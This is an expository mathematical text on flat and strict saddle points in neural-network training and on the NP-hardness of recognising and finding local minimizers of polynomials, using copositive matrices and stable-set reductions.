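With four weights, each one only doubles in the first 3,750 time units, and the loss falls by $0.00000015$. The gradient at the start has length $0.000002$, so most stopping rules would end the run immediately. With step size $0.1$, ordinary gradient descent needs about 50,000 steps to leave the saddle.

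Only the small weights cause the delay. If one of the four weights starts at $1$ and the other three at $0.01$, the three small ones follow the law for $N = 3$, and the run takes about 100 time units.

### Deep linear networks

Replacing the numbers with matrices gives a deep linear network, which maps an input $x$ to $W_N \cdots W_1 x$ with no activation function between the layers. The network can compute only linear functions, so it has no practical advantage over linear regression, but its squared error is a nonconvex function of the weights.

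Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimizer of this loss is global and every other critical point is a saddle, for any depth and any layer widths, which settled a conjecture from 1989. The theorem assumes that certain matrices built from the data have full rank and distinct eigenvalues, which random data normally satisfy. Every saddle is strict with one hidden layer, but with two or more some are flat, including the point where all weights are zero, for the same reason as in the product loss.

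Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, worked out exactly which saddles are flat, under the same kind of assumptions. Let $Y$ be the matrix of target outputs. Linear regression can explain part of $\|Y\|^2$, and this part splits into contributions $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots$ from separate directions. At a critical point, the network fits some set $S$ of these directions as well as regression does and ignores the rest, so the sum of squared errors is

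$$\|Y\|^2 - \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i.$$

The number of directions in $S$ cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer.

Suppose $\|Y\|^2 = 8$, the contributions are $4$, $2$ and $1$, and the narrowest layer has width 2. The global minimum is $8 - 4 - 2 = 2$, and the other critical values are $3, 4, 5, 6, 7$ and $8$. Achour and colleagues prove that a saddle can be flat only if the fitted set $S$ consists of the largest contributions, so here only saddles with loss $8$ (nothing fitted) or $4$ (only the largest fitted) can be flat. Every saddle with loss $3$, $5$, $6$ or $7$ is strict, because descent can swap a small contribution for a larger one.

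At the losses $8$ and $4$, a network with at least three weight matrices has both strict and flat saddles. To reduce the loss there, the network has to carry one more direction through all its layers. Sometimes changing two layers is enough, and the loss then falls in proportion to the square of the change, so the saddle is strict. If changing any two layers still leaves a bottleneck in another layer, three or more layers have to change together and the saddle is flat. This always happens when three of the weight matrices have rank equal to the size of $S$. In the product loss with four weights, $(0,0,1,1)$ is a strict saddle, $(0,0,0,1)$ is flat with order 2, and the origin is flat with order 3.

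Achour and colleagues also tested how much this difference matters in training. They fitted a five-layer linear network to random data using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Each run started from a point near a strict or a flat saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Adam left the strict saddles quickly but typically spent many epochs near the flat ones, where the loss curve looked just as it would at a minimum. This is one small experiment, but it shows that flat saddles can slow training even when it does not start very close to them.

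How often gradient descent encounters a flat saddle depends on the network's width. Achour and colleagues cite a proof that, with one neuron per layer, gradient descent from standard random initializations can take exponential time. If the weights are independent standard Gaussians, their product over $N$ layers typically shrinks like $0.53^N$, so with 50 layers it is about $10^{-14}$ and the gradient is tiny. Others have proved that, with wide enough layers, gradient descent from a commonly used random initialization reaches a global minimizer in polynomial time, and Achour and colleagues show that such runs encounter no flat saddles on the way.

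### Escape times in nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the law for the product loss to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, in work posted in May 2026 and revised that September. They study fully connected networks with a single output, trained by gradient flow on squared error. The first $r$ layers start with weights of small size $\varepsilon$, and the other layers start at ordinary size. Let $T_r$ be the time to leave the saddle near the origin, and let $\Gamma = \big\|\mathbb{E}[y\,x]\big\|$. Up to constant factors,

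$$T_1 \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma}, \qquad T_2 \approx \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}, \qquad T_r \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{r-2}} \ \text{ for } r \ge 3.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the target, and $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the target correlates with the inputs. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not on the total depth, so a very deep network with two small layers has only a logarithmic delay.

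The reduction to a single growing number works because tanh and similar functions are almost linear near zero. In a linear network the difference between the squared norms of neighboring layers never changes, which is the matrix version of the constant $w_i^2 - w_j^2$ above. With an activation function $\sigma$, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on

$$z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z),$$

where $z$ is the input to a neuron. For tanh this is about $-\tfrac{2}{3}z^3$, which is less than a millionth at $z = 0.01$. Rawal and DeWeese prove that the drift stays negligible until the network has left the saddle, so the small layers grow together as the equal weights did.

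Their experiments tested the formula for $r$ from 1 to 6. For each $r$ they measured one run to fix the unknown constant, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times for other values of $\varepsilon$. A constant fitted on a single MNIST (handwritten digits) condition also predicted the times on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For $r = 4$, the constant changed by less than 10% when the starting scale grew fivefold, and the percentage was nearly the same for each of three activation functions. The predictions also held when ordinary or stochastic gradient descent replaced gradient flow.

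The dependence on $\Gamma$ also held in a more demanding test, with targets that combine several features. The features' correlations with the inputs can partly cancel, and $\Gamma$ accounts for this. Predictions based on $\Gamma$ were off by 0.8% on average, while three alternatives that left out the angles between the features were off by 38% to 49%.

The theorem covers only the first escape, after which the network has fitted little more than the linear part of the target, and it does not cover ReLU. It also assumes that the starting network correlates slightly with the target in the right direction. If $\Gamma = 0$, the formula gives no finite escape time. This happens for $y = x_1x_2$ with independent, symmetric inputs, and for the parity function. In the tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues, parity leads to saddles whose order grows with the number of inputs.

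### Which flat saddles gradient flow avoids

Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to a strict saddle from almost no starting point. This result does not extend to all flat saddles. On $x^2 + y^3$, gradient flow converges to the flat saddle at the origin from every point in the half-plane $y > 0$. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) identifies a class of flat saddles that are still avoided from almost every starting point.

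Their method replaces the saddle by the sphere of all directions leaving it. Put the saddle at the origin and write a nearby point as $x = ru$, with $r$ the distance and $u$ a unit vector. If $k$ is the degree of the lowest term that does not vanish, then

$$f(x) \approx f(0) + r^k p(u)$$

for some function $p$ on the sphere. To leading order, gradient flow is

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -k\,r^{k-1}p(u), \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = -r^{k-2}\,\nabla p(u).$$

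Both right-hand sides contain the factor $r^{k-2}$, which makes the flow slow near the saddle when $k \ge 3$. Removing it changes the speed but not the path:

$$\frac{dr}{ds} = -k\,r\,p(u), \qquad \frac{du}{ds} = -\nabla p(u).$$

Now the direction $u$ keeps moving downhill on $p$ even as $r$ approaches zero. A path can end at the saddle only if its direction settles at critical points of $p$ where $p \ge 0$, because the distance $r$ grows wherever $p$ is negative. If every such critical point has a direction of negative curvature on the sphere, each one behaves like a strict saddle and the usual stable manifold argument applies. If the critical points of $p$ are also isolated, the starting points that converge to the original saddle have zero volume.

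For the monkey saddle, $p = \cos 3\theta$. The critical points with $p \ge 0$ are the three ridges, which are maxima of $p$, so almost every path turns away from them into a valley. The theorem also covers the product loss with three weights. With four weights, its isolation condition fails because the critical points of $p$ include whole circles (all directions with two coordinates equal to zero). Achour and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. If so, the result would extend to many saddles of deep linear networks. A shorter argument covers the origin of the product loss. Because $w_i^2 - w_j^2$ stays constant along a path, a path can reach the origin only if all the weights start with the same absolute value, and the set of such starting points has zero volume.

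The condition on $p$ excludes every flat saddle whose Hessian is not entirely zero. For example, $x^2 - y^4$ and $x^2 + y^3$ both have the lowest term $x^2$, which on the circle has a minimum of zero in the $y$ direction, with no negative curvature. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish them, although the flow avoids the saddle of the first and converges to that of the second from half the plane. The theorem also applies only to continuous time and gives no bound on the escape time.

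### Using third derivatives

Anandkumar and Ge gave a method that can leave saddles of order 2 by computing third derivatives. A critical point passes their test if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and the third derivative is zero along every direction $u$ with zero curvature. For functions whose third derivatives change at a bounded rate, they prove that a critical point passes the test exactly when it is a third-order local minimum.

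The test runs in polynomial time because cubic functions change sign when the direction is reversed. If the third derivative along $u$ is positive, the objective falls along $-u$. So it is enough to find any zero-curvature direction with a nonzero third derivative and then choose the sign.

The algorithm alternates two kinds of step:

1. It minimizes a quadratic approximation of the objective plus a cubic penalty on the step length. This is cubic regularization, which handles slopes and negative curvature.
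2. It looks for a subspace in which the Hessian is small and the third derivatives are large. If there is one, it draws random directions there until the third derivative along one is large enough, picks the sign that leads down, and moves.

The subspace in the second step has to include directions with slightly positive curvature. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at a flat saddle, but at nearby points its eigenvalues may all be positive, so a method that searched only directions of exactly zero curvature could stall there.

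If the region below the starting value is closed and bounded, every limit point of the method passes the third-order test, so the method does not converge to the monkey saddle or to the origin of the three-weight product loss. The origins of the four-weight product loss and of $x^2 - y^4$ still pass the test, because both have order 3. The method can also leave a local minimizer. On $x^2 - 100x^3 + x^4$, the third derivative at the local minimizer $0$ is so large that the method may jump out and find the global minimizer near $75$.

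These guarantees require much more computation in high dimension. A function of a thousand variables has a billion third derivatives. The random search needs only about two draws on average, but the third derivative it finds can be smaller than the total size of the third derivatives by a factor of about $n^{1.5}$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The guaranteed drop in the objective depends on the fourth power of this factor, so it shrinks like $n^{-6}$. Anandkumar and Ge did not try to improve this dependence on $n$.

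### When few directions lead down

In the monkey saddle, half of all directions lead down, and the sign change guarantees the same share whenever the lowest term is cubic. A quartic term has the same value at $u$ and $-u$, so the share can be far smaller. Take a fixed unit vector $a$ in $n$ dimensions and let

$$f(x) = \|x\|^4 - 4\,(a \cdot x)^4.$$

The origin is a saddle of order 3, and $f$ is negative only in directions within 45° of $a$ or $-a$. In two dimensions these directions make up half the circle, but in high dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to $a$.

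Each gradient flow run in the table starts at distance 1 from the origin, with $a \cdot x = 1/\sqrt{n}$, a typical size for a random direction. The flow first moves toward the saddle and then away from it, and the table gives the time until it is back at distance 1. The last column is for the strict saddle of $\|x\|^2 - 4(a \cdot x)^2$.

| Dimension $n$ | Share of directions leading down (flat saddle) | Time, flat saddle | Time, strict saddle |
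|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| 50 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | 61,000 | 0.30 |
| 100 | $1.4 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 0.36 |

On the strict saddle, the outward push along $a$ is $8(a \cdot x)$ and the inward pull is $2(a \cdot x)$, so any nonzero component along $a$ grows from the start. On the flat saddle, the outward push is $16(a \cdot x)^3$ and the inward pull is $4\|x\|^2 (a \cdot x)$. The ratio of push to pull at the start is $4/n$, so in 100 dimensions the push cancels only 4% of the pull. The path therefore moves toward the saddle while its direction turns very slowly toward $a$. By the time that direction points downhill, the path is only about $0.000004$ from the saddle. Since the slope is proportional to the cube of the distance, leaving from there takes billions of time units. The waiting time grows roughly like $e^{n/4}$.

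A random push can free descent from a strict saddle, but here it would have to land in one of the rare downhill directions, which in 100 dimensions would take about $7 \times 10^{15}$ attempts on average. In this example the direction $a$ can be read from the formula, but for an arbitrary quartic, even deciding whether any direction leads down is NP-hard.

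## Why recognising or finding a local minimizer is NP-hard

It is NP-hard to decide whether a quartic polynomial has a downhill direction at a given point, so recognising a local minimizer is also NP-hard. A proof appeared in 1987. The proof that finding a local minimizer is NP-hard did not appear until 2020, because it needs a different argument.

### Where the Hessian leaves the question open

Suppose an algorithm receives a formula for $f$ and a point $\bar{x}$, with no constraints, and has to decide whether $\bar{x}$ is a local minimizer. It can check in polynomial time whether $\bar{x}$ is a second-order point. If $\bar{x}$ is not, it cannot be a local minimizer. If $\bar{x}$ is a second-order point and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, it is a strict local minimizer, meaning that every other nearby point has a higher value. The remaining case is a second-order point whose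 Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Such a point may be a local minimizer or a flat saddle.

This case is easy for a quadratic function, which has no higher derivatives and so is constant along every direction of zero curvature. Ahmadi and Zhang show that it is also easy for cubic polynomials. If we move $\bar{x}$ to the origin and subtract the constant, the polynomial becomes $\tfrac12 x^T H x + c(x)$, where $c$ contains only third-degree terms. If $H$ has no negative eigenvalue, the origin is a local minimizer exactly when $\nabla c(u) = 0$ for every $u$ with $Hu = 0$.

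To see why, suppose that $g = \nabla c(u)$ is not zero for such a $u$, and move along the curve $x(t) = tu - st^2 g$ with a small $s > 0$. The polynomial then equals

$$t^3 c(u) + t^4\Big(\tfrac12 s^2\, g^T H g - s\|g\|^2\Big) + \text{terms in } t^5 \text{ and higher}.$$

If $c(u) \neq 0$, a small $t$ of the right sign makes this negative. If $c(u) = 0$, a small enough $s$ makes the bracket negative. Conversely, suppose $\nabla c(u)$ is zero for every such $u$. Write a nearby point as $x = u + v$, with $Hu = 0$ and $v$ perpendicular to the null space of $H$. Then $|c(x)|$ is at most a constant times $\|x\|\,\|v\|^2$, which near the origin is no larger than $\tfrac12 v^T H v$.

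The condition is quick to check because each entry of $\nabla c(u)$ is a quadratic form in $u$, so only its coefficients matter. For $x^2y + y^2$, the vector $u = (1,0)$ gives $\nabla c(u) = (0,1)$, so the origin is a saddle. The third-derivative test of Anandkumar and Ge does not detect this saddle, because $c(u) = 0$.

With fourth-degree terms, there is no efficient test of this kind unless P = NP.

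### Copositive matrices

Murty and Kabadi (1987) proved this in *Some NP-Complete Problems in Quadratic and Nonlinear Programming*. They observed that many textbooks and software manuals gave readers the impression that algorithms for nonconvex problems converge to a local minimizer. Their results showed that even checking whether an algorithm has done so can be hard.

The proof uses copositive matrices. A symmetric $n \times n$ matrix $M$ is copositive if $x^T M x \ge 0$ for every vector $x$ with no negative entry. It is positive semidefinite if the same inequality holds for all vectors $x$. Gaussian elimination tests positive semidefiniteness in about $n^3$ steps, but no efficient test for copositivity is known.

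Now write $x^2$ for the vector with entries $x_1^2, \dots, x_n^2$ and define the quartic

$$p(x) = (x^2)^T M\, x^2.$$

Every vector with no negative entry is a vector of squares, so $p$ is nonnegative everywhere exactly when $M$ is copositive. Since $p(tx) = t^4 p(x)$, if $p$ is negative anywhere, it is also negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The origin is therefore a local minimizer of $p$ exactly when $M$ is copositive. The first, second and third derivatives of $p$ vanish at the origin for every $M$, so they cannot determine whether the origin is a local minimizer.

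The same question arises for a quadratic function under linear constraints. The origin is a local minimizer of $x^T M x$ subject to $x \ge 0$ exactly when $M$ is copositive. At the origin, all $n$ constraints hold with equality and the gradient is zero, so the multipliers, which measure how strongly the objective pushes against each constraint, are also zero. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, describes having many such constraints with zero multipliers as the hard case. Bomze's *Copositivity for second-order optimality conditions in general smooth optimization problems* states that second-order conditions based on copositivity are necessary and sufficient for local optimality when the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. The copositivity test is therefore the only hard step in recognising a local minimizer of such a problem.

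Murty and Kabadi reduced the subset sum problem to this test. The problem is to decide whether some of the positive whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_n$ add up to a target $d_0$. For variables $y_j$ and $s_j$ that are not negative, and a large constant $\delta$, the function

$$\Big(\sum_j d_j y_j - d_0\Big)^2 + \delta \sum_j (y_j + s_j - 1)^2 + \sum_j y_j s_j$$

is never negative. It is zero only if every $y_j$ is $0$ or $1$ and the chosen numbers add up to $d_0$. Further steps turn the function into a quadratic form and subtract a tiny amount, so that the form takes a negative value exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

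Checking that a matrix $M$ is not copositive is NP-complete, and it is in NP because a single $x \ge 0$ with $x^T M x < 0$ proves it. For the quadratic program of minimizing $x^T M x$ over $x \ge 0$, it is also NP-complete to check that a point is not a local minimizer, or that the objective has no lower bound. In 1988 Pardalos and Schnitger proved that checking local optimality is NP-hard for quadratic functions under linear constraints.

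Like the two-pile puzzle, the subset sum problem is hard only when the numbers have many digits. The 1987 proof therefore did not rule out an efficient algorithm for matrices with small entries. Ahmadi and Zhang point out that a reduction from a graph problem, with much smaller entries, also rules out such an algorithm.

### A quartic built from a graph

A stable set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the largest stable set. Deciding whether $\alpha \ge r$ for a given integer $r$ is NP-hard. Swapping edges and non-edges turns this into the problem of deciding whether a graph has $r$ vertices that are all joined to each other.

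Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of the graph, which has a $1$ for each pair of vertices joined by an edge and $0$ elsewhere. Let $I$ be the identity matrix and $J$ the matrix of all ones. For a number $k > 0$, define

$$M = k(A + I) - J, \qquad x^T M x = k\, x^T(A+I)x - \Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2.$$

A theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 connects this matrix to $\alpha$. In terms of stable sets, the smallest value of $x^T(A+I)x$ over all $x \ge 0$ with entries adding up to $1$ is exactly $1/\alpha$. Ahmadi and Hall (2017) prove the theorem for groups of mutually connected vertices in *ORF 523 Lecture 14*, and the same argument works for stable sets:

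1. Giving weight $1/\alpha$ to each vertex of a largest stable set, and $0$ to the rest, produces the value $\alpha \times 1/\alpha^2 = 1/\alpha$. The minimum is therefore at most $1/\alpha$.
2. Among all minimizers, take one with as few nonzero entries as possible. Suppose that an edge joins two of its vertices $i$ and $j$ with positive weight. Shifting weight $t$ from $j$ to $i$ changes the value linearly in $t$, because the $t^2$ terms are $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.
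3. Small shifts are possible in both directions, so at a minimizer the linear change must be zero. Weight can therefore move from $j$ to $i$ at no cost until $j$ has none left. This gives a minimizer with fewer nonzero entries, which is a contradiction.
4. The vertices with positive weight therefore form a stable set of some size $s \le \alpha$. The value is then the sum of the squared weights, which is at least $1/s$ and so at least $1/\alpha$.

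It follows that for every $x \ge 0$

$$x^T M x \ge \Big(\frac{k}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2,$$

with equality for some nonzero $x$. So $M$ is copositive exactly when $\alpha \le k$, and the origin is a local minimizer of $p$ exactly when $\alpha \le k$.

The smallest interesting graph is a path with three vertices, where edges join vertex 2 to vertices 1 and 3. Its largest stable set is $\{1, 3\}$, so $\alpha = 2$. With $y_i = x_i^2$, the quartics for $k = 1.5$ and $k = 2.5$ are

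$$p_{1.5} = \tfrac12(y_1^2 + y_2^2 + y_3^2) + y_1y_2 + y_2y_3 - 2y_1y_3,$$

$$p_{2.5} = \tfrac32(y_1^2 + y_2^2 + y_3^2) + 3y_1y_2 + 3y_2y_3 - 2y_1y_3.$$

At $(1,0,1)$ the first equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - 2 = -1$. Along the line through the origin and that point it equals $-t^4$, so the origin is not a local minimizer. The second equals $\tfrac12(y_1^2 + y_3^2) + (y_1 - y_3)^2 + \tfrac32 y_2^2 + 3y_1y_2 + 3y_2y_3$, which is positive everywhere except at the origin, so the origin is a strict local minimizer. Both Hessians are zero at the origin.

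Eigenvalues of $M$ do not settle the matter either. For $k = 2.5$, $M$ has an eigenvalue of about $-1.18$, but its eigenvector has entries of both signs and so does not violate copositivity. A more useful check is to write $M$ as $P + N$, where $P$ is positive semidefinite and $N$ has no negative entry. Any such matrix is copositive, and semidefinite programming can search for the two parts. For the path with $k = 2.5$,

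$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues of the matrix on the left are $0.5$, $1.5$ and $2.5$.

This check already fails for a ring of five vertices. There $\alpha = 2$, so $M$ is copositive for $k = 2$. Its entries are $1$ on the diagonal and for neighbors, and $-1$ for all other pairs. Suppose $M = P + N$. For two vertices $i$ and $j$ that are not neighbors, let $x$ have a $1$ in positions $i$ and $j$ and $0$ elsewhere. Then $x^T M x = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, so $x^T P x = 0$ and therefore $Px = 0$. This means column $i$ of $P$ is the negative of column $j$. The pairs that are not neighbors also form a ring of five, and going once around it changes the sign five times, so every column equals its own negative and $P = 0$. But then $N = M$, which is impossible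 because $M$ has negative entries.

### From recognising to finding

A hard recognition problem does not imply a hard search problem, as the small quadratic $2x_1x_2 - 2x_2^2$ on $x \ge 0$ has already shown. Its matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

is not copositive, so the origin is not a local minimizer, yet $(1,0)$ is one. An algorithm that found a local minimizer of such a function would not always reveal whether the matrix is copositive.

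Ahmadi and Zhang therefore needed matrices for which $p$ has no local minimizer unless the origin is one. They chose the graph matrix with $k = r - \tfrac12$, where $r$ is the size of the stable set in question. They prove that, for any non-integer $k$, $p$ has a local minimizer exactly when $\alpha < k$.

If $\alpha < k$, then $p$ is positive except at the origin, which is a strict local minimizer. If $\alpha > k$, the origin is not a local minimizer, and the proof must show that no other point is one either. Every local minimizer is a second-order point, so suppose that $\bar{x} \ne 0$ is a second-order point. Let $S$ be the set of its nonzero coordinates, $M_S$ the submatrix of $M$ with rows and columns in $S$, and $y$ the vector of squares $\bar{x}_i^2$ for $i$ in $S$.

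1. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $x_i$ is $4x_i$ times the $i$-th entry of $Mx^2$. For the gradient to vanish, $M_S\, y$ must be zero.
2. Within the coordinates in $S$, the Hessian is then $8DM_SD$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the nonzero entries of $\bar{x}$. Since $D$ is invertible and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, $M_S$ has none either, so $M_S$ is copositive.
3. $M_S$ is the graph matrix of the smaller graph on the vertices in $S$. Let $\alpha_S$ be the size of its largest stable set. Copositivity implies $\alpha_S \le k$.
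4. From the first step, $y^T M_S\, y = 0$, although every entry of $y$ is positive. The inequality for graph matrices would make this value positive if $\alpha_S$ were less than $k$. So $\alpha_S \ge k$.
5. Therefore $\alpha_S = k$, which is impossible because $\alpha_S$ is a whole number and $k$ is not.

For the path with $k = 1.5$, the origin is the only critical point, because $M_S\,y = 0$ has no positive solution $y$ for any $S$. Other graphs can have nonzero critical points, so second derivatives are needed in general. One example, again with $k = 1.5$, is the graph with six vertices in two groups of three and an edge between every two vertices in different groups. At $x = (1,1,1,1,1,1)$ the gradient of $p$ is zero, but the curvature in the direction $(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)$ is $-24$, so the point is a strict saddle.

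It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a quartic polynomial has a local minimizer. Deciding whether it has a strict one is also NP-hard, because every local minimizer in this construction is strict. The same result holds for quadratic functions on the region $x \ge 0$, with $x^T M x$ in place of $p$. After doubling $M$ to remove the halves, no coefficient of $x^T M x$ needs to be larger than a small multiple of $n$.

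### Finding a local minimizer in a polytope

In 1992, Pardalos and Vavasis asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a local minimizer of a quadratic function over a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear constraints. Some local minimizer always has rational coordinates with only polynomially many digits, so the length of the answer is not what makes the problem hard. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even find a point within distance $c^n$ of a local minimizer, where $n$ is the number of variables, for any constant $c$.

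The proof cuts off the region $x \ge 0$ at a large total:

$$\text{minimize } q(x) = x^T M x \quad \text{subject to } x \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i x_i \le B, \qquad B = \lceil 3c^n\sqrt{n}\,\rceil.$$

Here $M$ is the graph matrix with $k = r - \tfrac12$. The number $B$ is very large, but it has only about $n \log_2 c$ binary digits, so the problem's description has polynomial length.

1. Suppose the graph has no stable set of size $r$, so $\alpha < k$. Then $q(x) > 0$ for every permitted $x \ne 0$. Since $q(tx) = t^2 q(x)$, shrinking $x$ slightly toward the origin lowers the value. The origin is the only local minimizer.
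2. Suppose the graph has a stable set of size $r$, so $\alpha > k$, and suppose some local minimizer $\bar{x}$ has a total below $B$. The upper limit plays no role near $\bar{x}$, so $\bar{x}$ is also a local minimizer of $q$ on the whole region $x \ge 0$. The point with coordinates $\sqrt{\bar{x}_i}$ is then a local minimizer of the quartic $p$, and $p$ has none. So every local minimizer lies on the face where the total equals $B$.
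3. Every point on that face is at least $B/\sqrt{n} \ge 3c^n$ from the origin. A point within $c^n$ of a local minimizer therefore has length at most $c^n$ if there is no stable set of size $r$, and at least $2c^n$ if there is one.

An algorithm that came that close to any local minimizer would thus solve the stable set problem, with no extra work beyond measuring the length of its output.

For the three-vertex path with $B = 6$, the only local minimizer is the origin when $k = 2.5$ and $(3,0,3)$, where $q = -9$, when $k = 1.5$. The difficulty therefore does not come from a large number of local minimizers.

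The region grows along with the distance $c^n$, so that distance is less extreme than it looks. In another version of the theorem, with $B = 2n$ and whole-number data no larger than $2n$, finding a point within $0.99\sqrt{n}$ of a local minimizer is still NP-hard. The face is then $2\sqrt{n}$ from the origin, so a point that misses a local minimizer by almost half that distance is still enough to solve the stable set problem.

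Pardalos and Vavasis also asked whether the search becomes easier when a problem has only one local minimizer. Ahmadi and Zhang partly answer this by showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a problem has exactly one local minimizer and return it if so. Their result leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for problems known in advance to have exactly one local minimizer. The proof also doesn't show whether finding a critical point is hard, because the origin satisfies the first-order conditions whether or not the stable set exists.

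### Local minimizers of fourth order

An unconstrained quartic may have no local minimizer, so a search problem needs a function guaranteed to have one. Anandkumar and Ge obtain such a function by adding a term of degree six. They call a point a fourth-order local minimum if, near it, the function decreases by at most a constant times the fifth power of the distance from the point. Every true local minimizer meets this condition. They prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, so their third-order method cannot be extended efficiently to fourth order unless P = NP.

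Let $f$ be a polynomial in which every term has degree four, scaled so that $|f| \le 1$ on the unit sphere, and let

$$g(x) = f(x) + \|x\|^6.$$

Along a ray $tu$ from the origin, with $u$ a unit vector, $g$ equals $f(u)t^4 + t^6$. For $t > 0$, its derivative can vanish only if $t^2 = -\tfrac23 f(u)$, which requires $f(u) < 0$. If $f$ is nowhere negative, the origin is therefore the only critical point of $g$, and it is the global minimizer. If $f$ is negative somewhere, $g$ decreases at order $t^4$ along some ray from the origin, so the origin is not a fourth-order local minimum, and every point that is one has $f < 0$. An algorithm that found a fourth-order local minimum would thus determine whether $f$ is ever negative.

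The function $g$ is well behaved. It has a global minimizer inside the unit ball, its derivatives there have moderate bounds, and it increases along every ray outside the ball. For the path with $k = 1.5$, its minimum is only $-1/432$, at $(0.289, 0, 0.289)$ and at the points with some signs reversed.

The third-order method relied on a cubic term changing sign when the direction is reversed. A quartic term keeps its sign, so the algorithm has to find a direction where the term is negative, and for the graph quartics this means finding a large stable set.

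### Approximate local minimizers

A practical algorithm needs only an approximate answer. For a radius $\delta$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, one could accept any point $x$ such that no permitted point within distance $\delta$ has a value lower by more than $\epsilon$. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, show that the difficulty depends on how $\epsilon$ compares with $\delta^2$. (They work with local maxima, which only reverses the sign.)

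If $\epsilon$ is about $L\delta^2$ or larger, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, the problem is easy. Within distance $\delta$ of a critical point, the function can fall by at most $L\delta^2/2$, so an accurate enough approximate critical point satisfies the definition.

If $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta^2/(16n^2)$, the problem is NP-hard, even for quadratic functions on the cube $[0,1]^n$. Their function is the graph form again, up to scale and sign, and with a whole number $k$:

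$$q(x) = x^T(A+I)x - \frac{1}{k}\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2.$$

If $\alpha < k$, $q$ is positive except at the origin. From a point of length at least $\delta/2$, a step of length $\delta/2$ toward the origin lowers $q$ by more than $\delta^2/(4n^2)$, so only points shorter than $\delta/2$ qualify. If $\alpha > k$, only points longer than $\delta/2$ qualify. From a shorter point, either scaling it up or moving to a small multiple of the best point on a largest stable set lowers $q$ by at least $\delta^2/(8n^2)$. Running the algorithm for $k = 1, \dots, n$ and taking the smallest $k$ with a short output gives either $\alpha$ or $\alpha + 1$. Finding $\alpha$ to within 1 is NP-hard, because approximating it within much larger factors already is.

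Cai and colleagues extend the hardness to every tolerance of the form $\epsilon = g\,\delta^{2+c}$, where $c > 0$ is constant and $g$ is any fixed polynomial in the problem size. The hardness holds even for algorithms whose running time may grow polynomially in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, so it does not come from requiring high precision.

This does not conflict with the success of perturbed gradient descent, which finds approximate second-order points efficiently, because that guarantee is for problems without constraints. In that setting, if the Hessian changes at a rate of at most $\rho$ and the method runs until the gradient is about $\rho\delta^2$, the function can fall by only about $\rho\delta^3$ within distance $\delta$ of the result. In the cube, many coordinates can be at zero, where they can only increase, so a direction of negative curvature may lead out of the permitted region.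 Whether any permitted direction has negative curvature is again a copositivity question. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) discusses this problem. Checking a constrained second-order point in the strict sense, over all permitted directions, is coNP-hard when the number of variables can grow, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of variables.

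### Difficulty by degree

The next table combines results that Ahmadi and Zhang collected for unconstrained polynomials with results for constrained problems from Zhang's (2020) thesis, *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*. "Search" means finding a point of the stated kind or deciding that none exists.

| Degree of the objective | Search for a critical point | Recognise a local minimizer | Search for a local minimizer | Either task for local minimizers, with linear constraints |
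|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| 3 | NP-hard | polynomial time | semidefinite programs | NP-hard |
| 4 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Minimizing even a linear objective is NP-hard when the constraints are quadratic, because the NP-hard problem of minimizing a quadratic $p(x)$ under linear constraints can be written in this form. One adds a variable $\gamma$, requires $p(x) = \gamma$, and minimizes $\gamma$.

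The row for degree 3 is the surprising one. Local minimizers of cubics are easier to find partly because a cubic in one variable has at most one local minimizer unless it is constant. If a cubic in many variables has two local minimizers, its restriction to the line through them also has two, so it is constant on that line. All local minimizers therefore have the same value, and Ahmadi and Zhang prove that they form a convex set.

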